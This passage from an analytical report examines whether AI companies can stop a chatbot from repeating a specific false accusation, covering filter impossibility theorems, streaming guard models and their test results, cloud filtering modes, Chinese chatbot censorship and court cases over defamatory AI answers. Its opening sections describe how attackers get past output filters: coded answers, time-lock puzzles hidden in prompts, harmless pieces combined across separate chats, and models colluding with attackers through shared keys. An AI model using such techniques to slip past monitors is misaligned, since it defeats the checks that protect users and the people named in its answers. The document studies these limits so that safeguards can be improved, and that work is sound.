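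This is a serious problem for weapon instructions, because an attacker has a reason to arrange a code and decode the answer. Anthropic's decision to judge the question and answer together helps in practice, since the request for a code is often visible in the conversation. But the request may contain a program, and Rice's theorem limits what a filter can work out about programs. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who collect harmless pieces in separate chats and assemble them afterwards. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't stop that, even if it judges each one correctly.

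The theorem matters much less for Marta Quill, because the readers she worries about aren't asking for coded answers. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that recognises nearly all accusations written in plain English.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography instead in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem is about filters that read the user's prompt. It relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A large model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't. They prove that, if such puzzles exist, then for some models no fast filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

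Two other versions work even against filters with far more computing time, as long as the filters can't break standard encryption. In both, the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having its own public key.

Another theorem concerns filters that also read the answer. For any model, the researchers construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. The proof again requires time-lock puzzles, and it assumes that what counts as harmful is decided by an "oracle" the filter can't consult.

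The researchers built these models for the proofs and acknowledge that the ones in their main theorem behave in a contrived way. The theorems show that filters of this kind can't work for every possible model, but leave open whether, or how often, they fail on Claude or ChatGPT. Ball and colleagues still think the results should worry developers, because in computer security, attacks that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses.

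They conclude that safety can't come only from filters that have no access to a model's weights and internal workings. Anthropic's probe uses the model's activations, so the theorems don't rule it out, but they don't show that it is reliable either.

For false claims, the assumption about the oracle matters most. Before anyone complains, the company's filter is in roughly the position the theorem describes, because it can't tell from the answer alone whether Marta Quill was convicted and may have no record to consult. Her notice supplies that information. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where it is easy to determine whether an answer is harmful. Once the company has accepted her proof, the filter only has to recognise one claim in ordinary language, and no theorem rules out its doing that well.

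## Whether the check happens before the text appears

A filter that recognises the accusation against Marta Quill protects her only if it finishes before the user reads the answer. Many chatbots stream their answers, so a user may read the first sentence while the model is still writing the third.

### What waiting costs

The safest arrangement is to hold the whole answer until it has been checked. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the delay from test answers that averaged 160 tokens. A model that writes 40 tokens a second takes four seconds to write an answer of that length, and the paper's filter takes another 36 milliseconds to check it. The check therefore barely delays the end of the answer, but the user sees nothing for the first four seconds. With a 2,000-token answer, that wait would be 50 seconds.

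A company can avoid the wait by checking each token as the model writes it. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores every new token and stops the answer after k harmful ones, where the company chooses k. It performed about as well as filters that read complete answers, after reading only the first 18% of an answer on average. But a low k can stop a harmless answer because of a word or two, and a high k lets more harmful words through. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on another streaming filter, notes that partial text is also often ambiguous. For example, "Marta Quill was accused of fraud" might continue with "but the police had the wrong woman".

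SentGuard is a compromise between these two designs. The software collects tokens in a hidden buffer until it reaches a punctuation mark. Commas count, so the paper's "sentences" are typically about ten tokens long. SentGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, then reads the question and the answer so far and labels them safe, uncertain or unsafe. The user sees the new piece only if it passes. The model answering the question writes the next piece during this check.

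At 40 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 250 milliseconds to write, so SentGuard finishes each check long before the next piece is ready. The first words appear after about 0.3 seconds, and the checks delay the end of the answer by 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for each of the 16 checks would raise that delay to 576 milliseconds. Even at 320 tokens a second, when the model writes slightly faster than SentGuard can check, the estimated delay is about 100 milliseconds.

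Yu and colleagues got these figures by replaying recorded answers, and a busy service might be slower. The figures are still good evidence against the view of OpenAI's expert in the Walters case that intervening while the model was answering would make it less useful. A check of this kind adds very little delay, though it can still block good answers.

### How much the guards catch

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard and seven other models on five sets of answers. The table gives the averages, in percent. A safe answer counts as wrongly flagged if the guard flags it at any point.

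| Guard | Unsafe answers caught by the first piece | Caught by the second piece | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 80 | 91 | 7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 74 | 80 | 22 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 70 | 78 | 19 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 64 | 74 | 23 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 55 | 70 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 66 | 18 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 52 | 58 | 12 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 40 | 54 | 9 |

SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The comparison favours it somewhat, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini are general-purpose models that were given only a prompt, most of the other guards were built to judge complete answers, and one of the five test sets is the researchers' own. But SentGuard also led on WildGuardTest, an outside set, where it caught 89% by the second piece, compared with 71% for the best of the others.

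SentGuard's advantage is in judging answers early. It performed about as well as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard when all three could read complete answers. Training on partial answers seems to explain most of the early advantage, because a version of SentGuard trained only on complete answers caught just 61% by the second piece on WildGuardTest.

Checking an answer in pieces makes false positives more likely, because a safe answer has to pass every check. If each of 16 independent checks wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe text, 7.7% of safe answers would fail at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁶). The test sets contain a lot of borderline material, so the false positive rate in ordinary chats may be much lower than 7.41%. At 7.41%, the checks would wrongly block about 220 million of the 3 billion answers the invented chatbot gives each month.

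### When the first sentence is the false one

The 90.5% figure counts from the start of the answer. If SentGuard flags the answer only at the second piece, the user has already received the first. That may not matter with weapon instructions, which might open with "Here is what you will need" and get dangerous later. But if the first piece is "Marta Quill is a convicted fraudster," the user has already read the accusation, and stopping the rest does little to help Quill.

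To prevent this, the guard has to flag the first piece, which SentGuard did in 80% of unsafe answers. Some of the other 20% presumably began harmlessly, but the average doesn't separate those from the harmful first pieces SentGuard missed. A company therefore can't use it to work out how often a harmful first piece would get through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer doesn't eliminate all exposure, and that software can't take back text it has already released.

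*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful measure. It tested a guard, StreamGuard, on 813 unsafe answers in which the first harmful sentence was marked. That was the opening sentence in 91% of them. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of the marked sentence, 2.5% later and 4.9% never. If a buffer held each sentence until the guard had checked it, the other 7.4% of the harmful sentences would still reach the user. At that rate, four or five of the 60 monthly accusations against Marta Quill would still appear. Without a buffer, the user could have read most of the harmful sentence even when the guard flagged it by the end of that sentence.

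StreamGuard is designed to flag an answer before anything harmful appears. For each partial answer in the training data, the researchers had four models write four continuations each. Another model scored the 16 continuations for harm, and the researchers trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. A partial answer such as "To build a bomb, first you must" therefore gets a high score even though it contains no instructions yet.

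Forecasting helps much less when an accusation depends on one random choice of token. In the earlier example, "Marta Quill is a" continues with "convicted" 9% of the time, so even a perfect forecast at that point would be about 9%. A guard that stopped the answer there would block about ten good answers for every bad one. The risk becomes clear only once the model has picked "convicted", so the company has to keep that word in the buffer.

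The test results may also overstate how well guards work. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly all the harmful answers in typical collections are harmful from the start. A guard can therefore score well by judging the question alone. The question "Who is Marta Quill?" contains nothing that such a guard would flag.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard called ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld, on average, 87.7% of the harmful text. Withholding that much of a set of weapon instructions probably makes them useless, but the text that still appears could easily include a complete accusation.

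Checking short pieces can also make a filter flag harmless text. In "Marta Quill was convicted of fraud, according to a rumour that court records disprove", SentGuard's first piece would end at the comma and look like an accusation. A filter needs the rest of the sentence, and sometimes the rest of the answer, to recognise the denial.

When someone has sent a notice, the company can hold back the whole answer until the model has finished and the filter has checked it. For Marta Quill, this would add a few seconds to only 200 of the 3 billion questions asked each month, which would hardly harm the product. If her name first appears in the answer, the software can detect it in the hidden buffer and stop releasing text until the check is complete. The filter could still miss the accusation, but any accusation it caught would be caught before the user saw it.

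### Showing the text first and checking it afterwards

Some companies let customers show text before it has been checked. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure by default buffers the model's text, filters it and releases it in checked chunks. A customer can instead choose the Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token to the customer's application at once while the filters run alongside. If the filters find a violation, Azure stops the stream and signals the application. Microsoft guarantees this signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

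At 3.5 characters per token, Anthropic's figure for Claude, 1,000 characters is about 285 tokens, which takes about seven seconds to generate at 40 tokens a second. The average answer in SentGuard's delay estimates would be only about 560 characters long, so a user could read all of it before the signal arrived.

In Microsoft's example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The application receives the words one token at a time, and then a message that flags protected material in about 990 characters it has already received. Microsoft strongly recommends that the application act on such messages, for instance by redacting the text. It also warns that text flagged this late might not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims, so the customer may take on the legal risk in exchange for a faster display.

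When Microsoft (2023) announced the feature, customers had to apply, and only "approved, trusted customers" could use it. According to the current documentation, all customers can now use it, though Microsoft recommends the default for cases such as public chatbots in regulated industries. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two similar modes on Amazon's cloud service, where buffering is also the default.

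Buffering an answer doesn't guarantee that it was checked. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application can detect this from an error message that comes with the answer. A shop that wanted to be sure about Marta Quill would have to program its chatbot to look for that message and withhold any unchecked answer.

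The standard filters don't cover her case anyway. They screen for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Optional filters detect copied text, personal information and answers that the supplied documents don't support, but none checks whether a named person really has a conviction.

### Answers that vanish from the screen

In early 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek checked some answers only after users had begun to see them. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to display information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, DeepSeek gave a complete answer that disappeared seconds later.

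*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, describes a test in which DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the entire text vanished as soon as DeepSeek wrote "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name.

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, to DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They repeated every question five times and decrypted the traffic between their own computer and the chatbots' servers.

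All five services sometimes sent part or all of an answer and then blocked it. With DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, their computer received a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only a content warning. Baidu's chatbot sent the whole text and displayed just part of it.

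Chinese law requires these companies to keep forbidden text from users, and the authorities have reportedly ordered AI services to shut down for breaking the rules. Even so, the companies let forbidden text appear for a few seconds before deleting it. Deleting it helps, because users have less time to read it and can't copy it as easily, but they can still remember a short sentence. If an accusation against Marta Quill appeared and then vanished, users might even think it was true and that somebody wanted to hide it.

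Services were far more consistent when they blocked a question before the model answered than when they blocked the answer. Four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five runs, but of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer at least once, only 29 did so every time. The model may have written a different, acceptable answer in the other runs, so the output filters didn't necessarily miss forbidden text. But to be as consistent about Marta Quill as the services were in blocking questions, a company would have to refuse questions about her, including harmless ones.

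### Who holds the gate

In its own app, a company controls both the model and the display, so it can hold back every word until a check is complete. DeepSeek's answers appeared and then vanished because of how the company built its service. A buffer on its server would have kept them off the screen.

With an API, the developer can check the text before it leaves the developer's servers, but the deployer decides what happens next. Microsoft let all customers adjust how severe content had to be before its filters blocked it, but required special approval to turn the filters off, according to *Content filtering*, an older version of its guide. The shop could also collect the whole answer in its own software and compare it with Marta Quill's notice before displaying it, even if the developer had done nothing about her complaint. The shop may have to run this check itself, since ChatGPT's name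 blocks didn't extend to the API.

When a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't check those answers before users see them. Ablove and colleagues note that the blocking they found in the Chinese chatbots was absent from the open versions of the models. Behavior the developer trained into the weights remains in the released model, but others can change it. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on questions and answers about topics it had avoided, using about 300 topics that experts had identified, and released the result for anyone to download.

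Each deployer that runs its own copy then controls whether an answer is checked before it appears, so Marta Quill would have to send her notice to every one of them separately. The original developer could publish a corrected model but couldn't make anybody switch to it. If somebody runs the old version on a laptop, only that person could add a filter to block the accusation before reading it.

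## What happened after companies were told of a false statement

Marta Quill is invented, but real people and organisations have sent companies similar complaints, and courts and journalists have recorded some of the results. A complaint is a good test of per-output control if the company knew which statement was false and acted to stop it, and somebody then checked whether it reappeared. Few cases meet all three conditions. If the statement reappears before the company has acted, the fault lies in its complaint handling, and the case doesn't show whether a filter or a retrained model would have worked.

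| Complaint | False or misleading statement | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Munich publishers, 2026 | They run subscription scams | Google sent them to an online form and later reported a revision | A similar text appeared eight days after the notice, but the original texts had gone by the time of the ruling |
| Campact, 2025 | It gets much of its money from the German state | xAI left the post online | The post was still there 48 days after it appeared |
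| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, 2025 | He murdered two of his sons | OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT | The privacy group noyb reported that the accusation had stopped |
| Liver-test overviews, 2026 | Misleading "normal" results | Google removed the overviews for two questions | Similar questions still produced them |
| Marsha Blackburn, 2025 | An invented rape allegation against her | Google withdrew the model from one website | The model remained available elsewhere |
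| Robby Starbuck, 2025 | Several invented accusations | Disputed | He alleges that the accusations continued, and no court has decided whether they did |

### Two publishers and a scam they had nothing to do with

The Munich case has the fullest record. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), one of the publishers owns 12 imprints and sells their books through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When somebody typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. Google's own software was therefore steering people towards the kind of leading question most likely to produce an accusation.

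On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, customers ended up in paid subscriptions without realising it, and the firm kept changing its name to make itself harder to identify. The overview also linked the publishers to two other companies they had no connection with.

A search on 26 January produced another accusation, with different details. The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews. According to the second, the shop sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers couldn't remember. A filter that looked for sentences from the first overview would have missed this one. A filter using a list of names could also have failed, because the first overview misspelled GeraMond as "GeraMont", though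 both overviews contained the name Verlagshaus24.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and never mentioned the publishers. Google's system had apparently merged separate businesses into one. A source checker might have caught the mistake, but only if it compared the names as well as the claims. The court thought the claim about unexpected bills clearly came from the article, so a checker that ignored the names could have found the matching passage and approved the accusation.

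The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the text appeared again. They also emailed the letter, and Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address. It referred the lawyers to an online form, where they resubmitted the complaint. On 10 February, another search produced an overview that was similar in its main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

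At some point, searches for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" began to produce overviews that explicitly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that the original text was no longer available because of "a revision carried out via machine learning". It argued that there was therefore no risk of repetition and no urgent need for an order.

The court disagreed on 28 May. The judges accepted that the overviews varied and that the original ones were not appearing, "at least not currently". But Google had not signed the undertaking. They found that, even on Google's own account of its algorithms, nobody could reliably rule out the statements appearing again.

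### How much the finding proves

The overview of 10 February is weak evidence about what Google's engineers could do. Google had the complaint but was still asking questions about it two weeks later, and the judgment doesn't indicate that anyone had tried to stop the accusation by the 10th. Reuters reported Google's claim that it acts swiftly when an overview breaks its policies, but in this case Google took more than three weeks to ask the publishers' lawyers for details.

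The later overviews are more encouraging for Google, because they corrected the exact confusion the publishers had complained about. But the judgment doesn't describe the revision. Engineers may have targeted this error, or a routine update may have improved the answers generally. An AI Overview also depends on the web pages that the search finds, and those can change without any action by Google. The case can't be used as proof that a targeted fix works without knowing which of these happened.

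The court's finding on recurrence rests partly on a legal presumption. German courts generally presume that someone who has broken the law in this way may do it again, and defendants usually remove that presumption by signing an undertaking with a penalty. A newspaper that printed a false story and refused to sign could lose for the same reason, even though it fully controls its next edition. The judges did not have to measure how likely the accusation was to recur, and the judgment doesn't mention expert evidence on that question or a count of test searches.

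Google could have offered such a count. By the rule of three, 60,000 searches without the false statement would have put the probability that the exact same search would produce it below about 1 in 20,000. This would probably have been a better argument than an unexplained revision, but a court that wanted to reliably rule out a recurrence might still have rejected it.

### Responsible for an answer it couldn't rule out

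The judges held Google responsible because it controlled the system, and in the same judgment they found that the false statements might return. These findings are compatible because Google controls the system without choosing each sentence. It decides whether to offer AI Overviews, which model writes them and which checks they go through. The court considered that enough to hold Google responsible, much as Schneier and Sanders would hold an employer liable for what its staff write.

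Google had argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites. Under German law, an ordinary search engine is liable for a page it links to only after somebody reports an obvious violation. Google said the complaint had not shown one. It also said that it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies, and that the overview had not named the parent company.

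The court rejected this defence mainly because the overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google's system had also put the material into its own words and structure. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no website had connected them to the scam.

The judges also thought that Google could check its overviews by comparing them with the pages on which they are based, without investigating a publisher or contacting a website's owner. They suggested that a company might have to do this only after a complaint, but they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google argued at the hearing that AI search would become impossible if companies were liable for such statements, but according to the court it neither explained this nor supported it with evidence. In the Walters case, OpenAI had an expert whose evidence nobody rebutted,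 and this difference in evidence partly explains why the two courts reached different views on feasibility.

Warnings to users didn't help Google either. Google argued that people know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The judges replied that many readers see only a newspaper's front page, and that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

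German courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich judges considered AI Overviews a convenience, since ordinary links already make the web manageable. If Google switched off overviews for every search containing "Verlagshaus24", people would still get a page of links, whereas OpenAI's name blocks left ChatGPT users with an error message. If Google did this, an accusation could appear only in overviews for searches that didn't name the shop, such as a general question about publishers that trap their customers.

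### What the order covers

The order bans eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, and it isn't limited to Germany. Google had objected that the publishers hadn't specified the search terms, but the court said they didn't need to, because the overviews reproduced in the order already identify the statements. The ban therefore applies whatever the user types, which makes it a legal version of per-output control.

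Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. Suppose 200 people a month search for the shop and the banned claims appear in 1% of the overviews. That would be 24 violations a year, or up to €6 million if a court fined each one separately at the maximum. If the rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about one violation every eight years, and fines would average at most €30,000 a year. The order therefore gives Google a strong reason to make the claims rare, but much less reason to spend money making sure they never appear. German law also requires fault before a company can be fined for breaking such an order, so a company that had taken every reasonable precaution might not have to pay.

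Writing the list of banned claims was difficult because some customers had complained about the publishers online. Google submitted reviews describing poor customer service and paid subscriptions that the publishers hadn't fulfilled. The judges found that these reviews showed dissatisfaction, but did not show that anybody had signed up unknowingly. They considered the overview's claim that the business was dubious to be an opinion, which German law would normally protect, but banned it because it relied mainly on the false link to the other companies. A filter that enforced the order would have to allow "some customers were unhappy with the service" but block "the shop is known for dubious practices".

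The publishers lost on two claims, including one that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google may therefore repeat the unproven claim, even though it came from the same overview as the banned ones.

The other statement was that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. The judges rejected this, saying that neither overview contained such a statement. Yet the overview of 20 January, as LG München I reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions "auf unseriöse Weise" (in a dubious way) and collects debts. The judges may have thought that this described the scheme and not the publishers, but they did not say so. Three judges with the text in front of them reached a debatable conclusion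 about whether it contained a claim, so a classifier will sometimes give debatable results on such questions too.

### The appeal and the other German rulings

The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google announced in June that it would appeal. The copy in Bavaria's official database lists no decision by a higher court. Google said the case involved specific and narrow errors, but The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) noted that Google didn't explain how to distinguish these errors from AI Overviews in general. That distinction would matter to other publishers, which have no way of knowing whether a narrow error affects their own names.

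Days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought that users understand an AI summary as a digest of other people's websites, and declined to treat it as the search company's own commercial communication. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling in its appeal.

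According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a growing number of German decisions agree with the Munich court. One of them, from Hamm, can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In another, from September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. But PPC Land (2026) reported that the surgeons who brought that case lost because the court found that the overview was not false when read in full. These rulings will help settle who is responsible for an AI summary, but they contain little evidence on whether an engineer can keep a particular sentence out of it.

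### A post that nobody deleted

On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. Grok included Campact, a political campaign group, and claimed that it got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. It found out about the claim because the exchange was public on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*.

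In LG Hamburg (2025), the court banned the claim on 23 September. The judges decided without a hearing, partly because the post was still online 48 days after it appeared. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It added that people would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

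Deleting the post sooner would not have been technically difficult. Once Grok has posted an answer, it is stored text with an address, so a company can delete it without changing the model or controlling how it samples. The court order doesn't mention any complaint to xAI before Campact applied for the injunction, so xAI may have learned of the claim from the court papers. Even so, xAI had the chance to delete the post before the judges ruled and didn't do so.

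Keeping the claim out of Grok's future answers is much harder. *LG Hamburg*, an article on the German news site heise online, described the order as requiring xAI to ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim. The judges examined only the one post, so their decision doesn't show how often Grok would repeat the claim in a new conversation. Campact could search X for public repetitions but couldn't see private chats, where a false statement may reach many people before its subject hears of it.

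### Fixes for one question, one website and everyone

Google's handling of some health summaries is a better test, because Google had acted before anyone checked again. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave misleading figures for normal liver blood tests. The figures ignored differences such as age and sex, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought a worrying result was healthy. Google then removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range. But overviews still appeared when the newspaper tried similar searches using "LFT", short for liver function test.

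Blocking a question, like blocking a string, misses any wording that nobody has listed. A person searching for liver results isn't trying to get around a block, but may still do so by using whichever phrase comes to mind. The case doesn't show the best that Google could do, because the company may have chosen a quick measure while it worked on a broader one.

Withdrawing a whole model is more reliable. In the autumn of 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google because Gemma, one of its open-weight models, had made up an allegation when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Nobody could then get the accusation from Gemma on that website, however they phrased the question.

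Users of the website also lost all of Gemma's other answers. Developers could still reach the model through Google's API, and people who had downloaded the weights could keep running their copies. A company can therefore guarantee that a model won't make a statement in a particular product by removing the model from it. Google had other models to offer on the website, so removing Gemma was a much easier decision than withdrawing its main chatbot over one false sentence would be.

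OpenAI's change after the Holmen case affected far more people. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder a third. The answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Noyb, which had already complained about Max Schrems's birth date, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025.

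By then, according to noyb, ChatGPT had stopped making the accusation. OpenAI had given it the ability to search the web when people asked about somebody. This general improvement helped Holmen without OpenAI having to add the accusation to a table of barred statements. Search also suits the kind of error Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a model guesses because it has seen too little about a private person. Searches can now find plenty of accurate material about Holmen in news reports about the complaint.

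Noyb still wanted OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, because it feared that the false information remained in the model. That may be true, but ChatGPT could also have made the story up when it answered, in which case there was nothing specific to delete. Either way, ChatGPT could repeat the accusation if it answered without searching. A few answers without the accusation after the update wouldn't rule that out.

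### Announced safeguards

A test is better evidence of whether a fix works than a company's announcement. In early 2026, after a public outcry over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, xAI announced new restrictions. In March, a court in Amsterdam ruled against xAI in a case about such images, some of which were still getting past the restrictions.

xAI had to recognise a whole category of images rather than remove one false claim, and some users were deliberately trying to get around the restrictions, as they do with weapon instructions. The failures therefore don't show that a filter for one accusation against Marta Quill would do badly, but they do show why a complainant shouldn't accept the existence of a safeguard as evidence that it works. The publishers in the Munich case were in a similar position, because Google told the court about its revision without showing how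 often the accusation could still appear.

### What Starbuck's case could add

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google may eventually provide better evidence. He is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land, over false accusations that he attributes to several Google AI products. Some came from its early chatbot Bard in 2023 and others from Gemma in 2025. He alleges that they continued after he told the company about them. Google said in October 2025 that most of his claims concerned Bard errors that it had dealt with in 2023.

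Both could be telling the truth if Google stopped Bard from repeating one accusation and a newer model then generated a different false one. A table of barred statements would not have caught the new accusation, because nobody had reported it. Notice-and-blocking could not solve Starbuck's problem in that case, since each complaint covers one claim and the model keeps producing different ones. If the same accusation returned after Google had accepted that it was false, that would be much stronger evidence that the fix had failed or that Google had never made one.

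Judge Adams's ruling in July 2026 didn't settle this, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the case could succeed if the allegations are true.

If Starbuck's case against Google goes further, his lawyers can ask for records that the public has not seen in the other cases. The most useful ones would show when each notice reached somebody able to act on it, what that person changed, and how often the accusation appeared before and after. If the records showed that nobody had changed anything, a court could find Google at fault without learning anything about the limits of the technology. If engineers had built a filter for the reported accusation and users still saw the accusation, the records would show how the filter failed.
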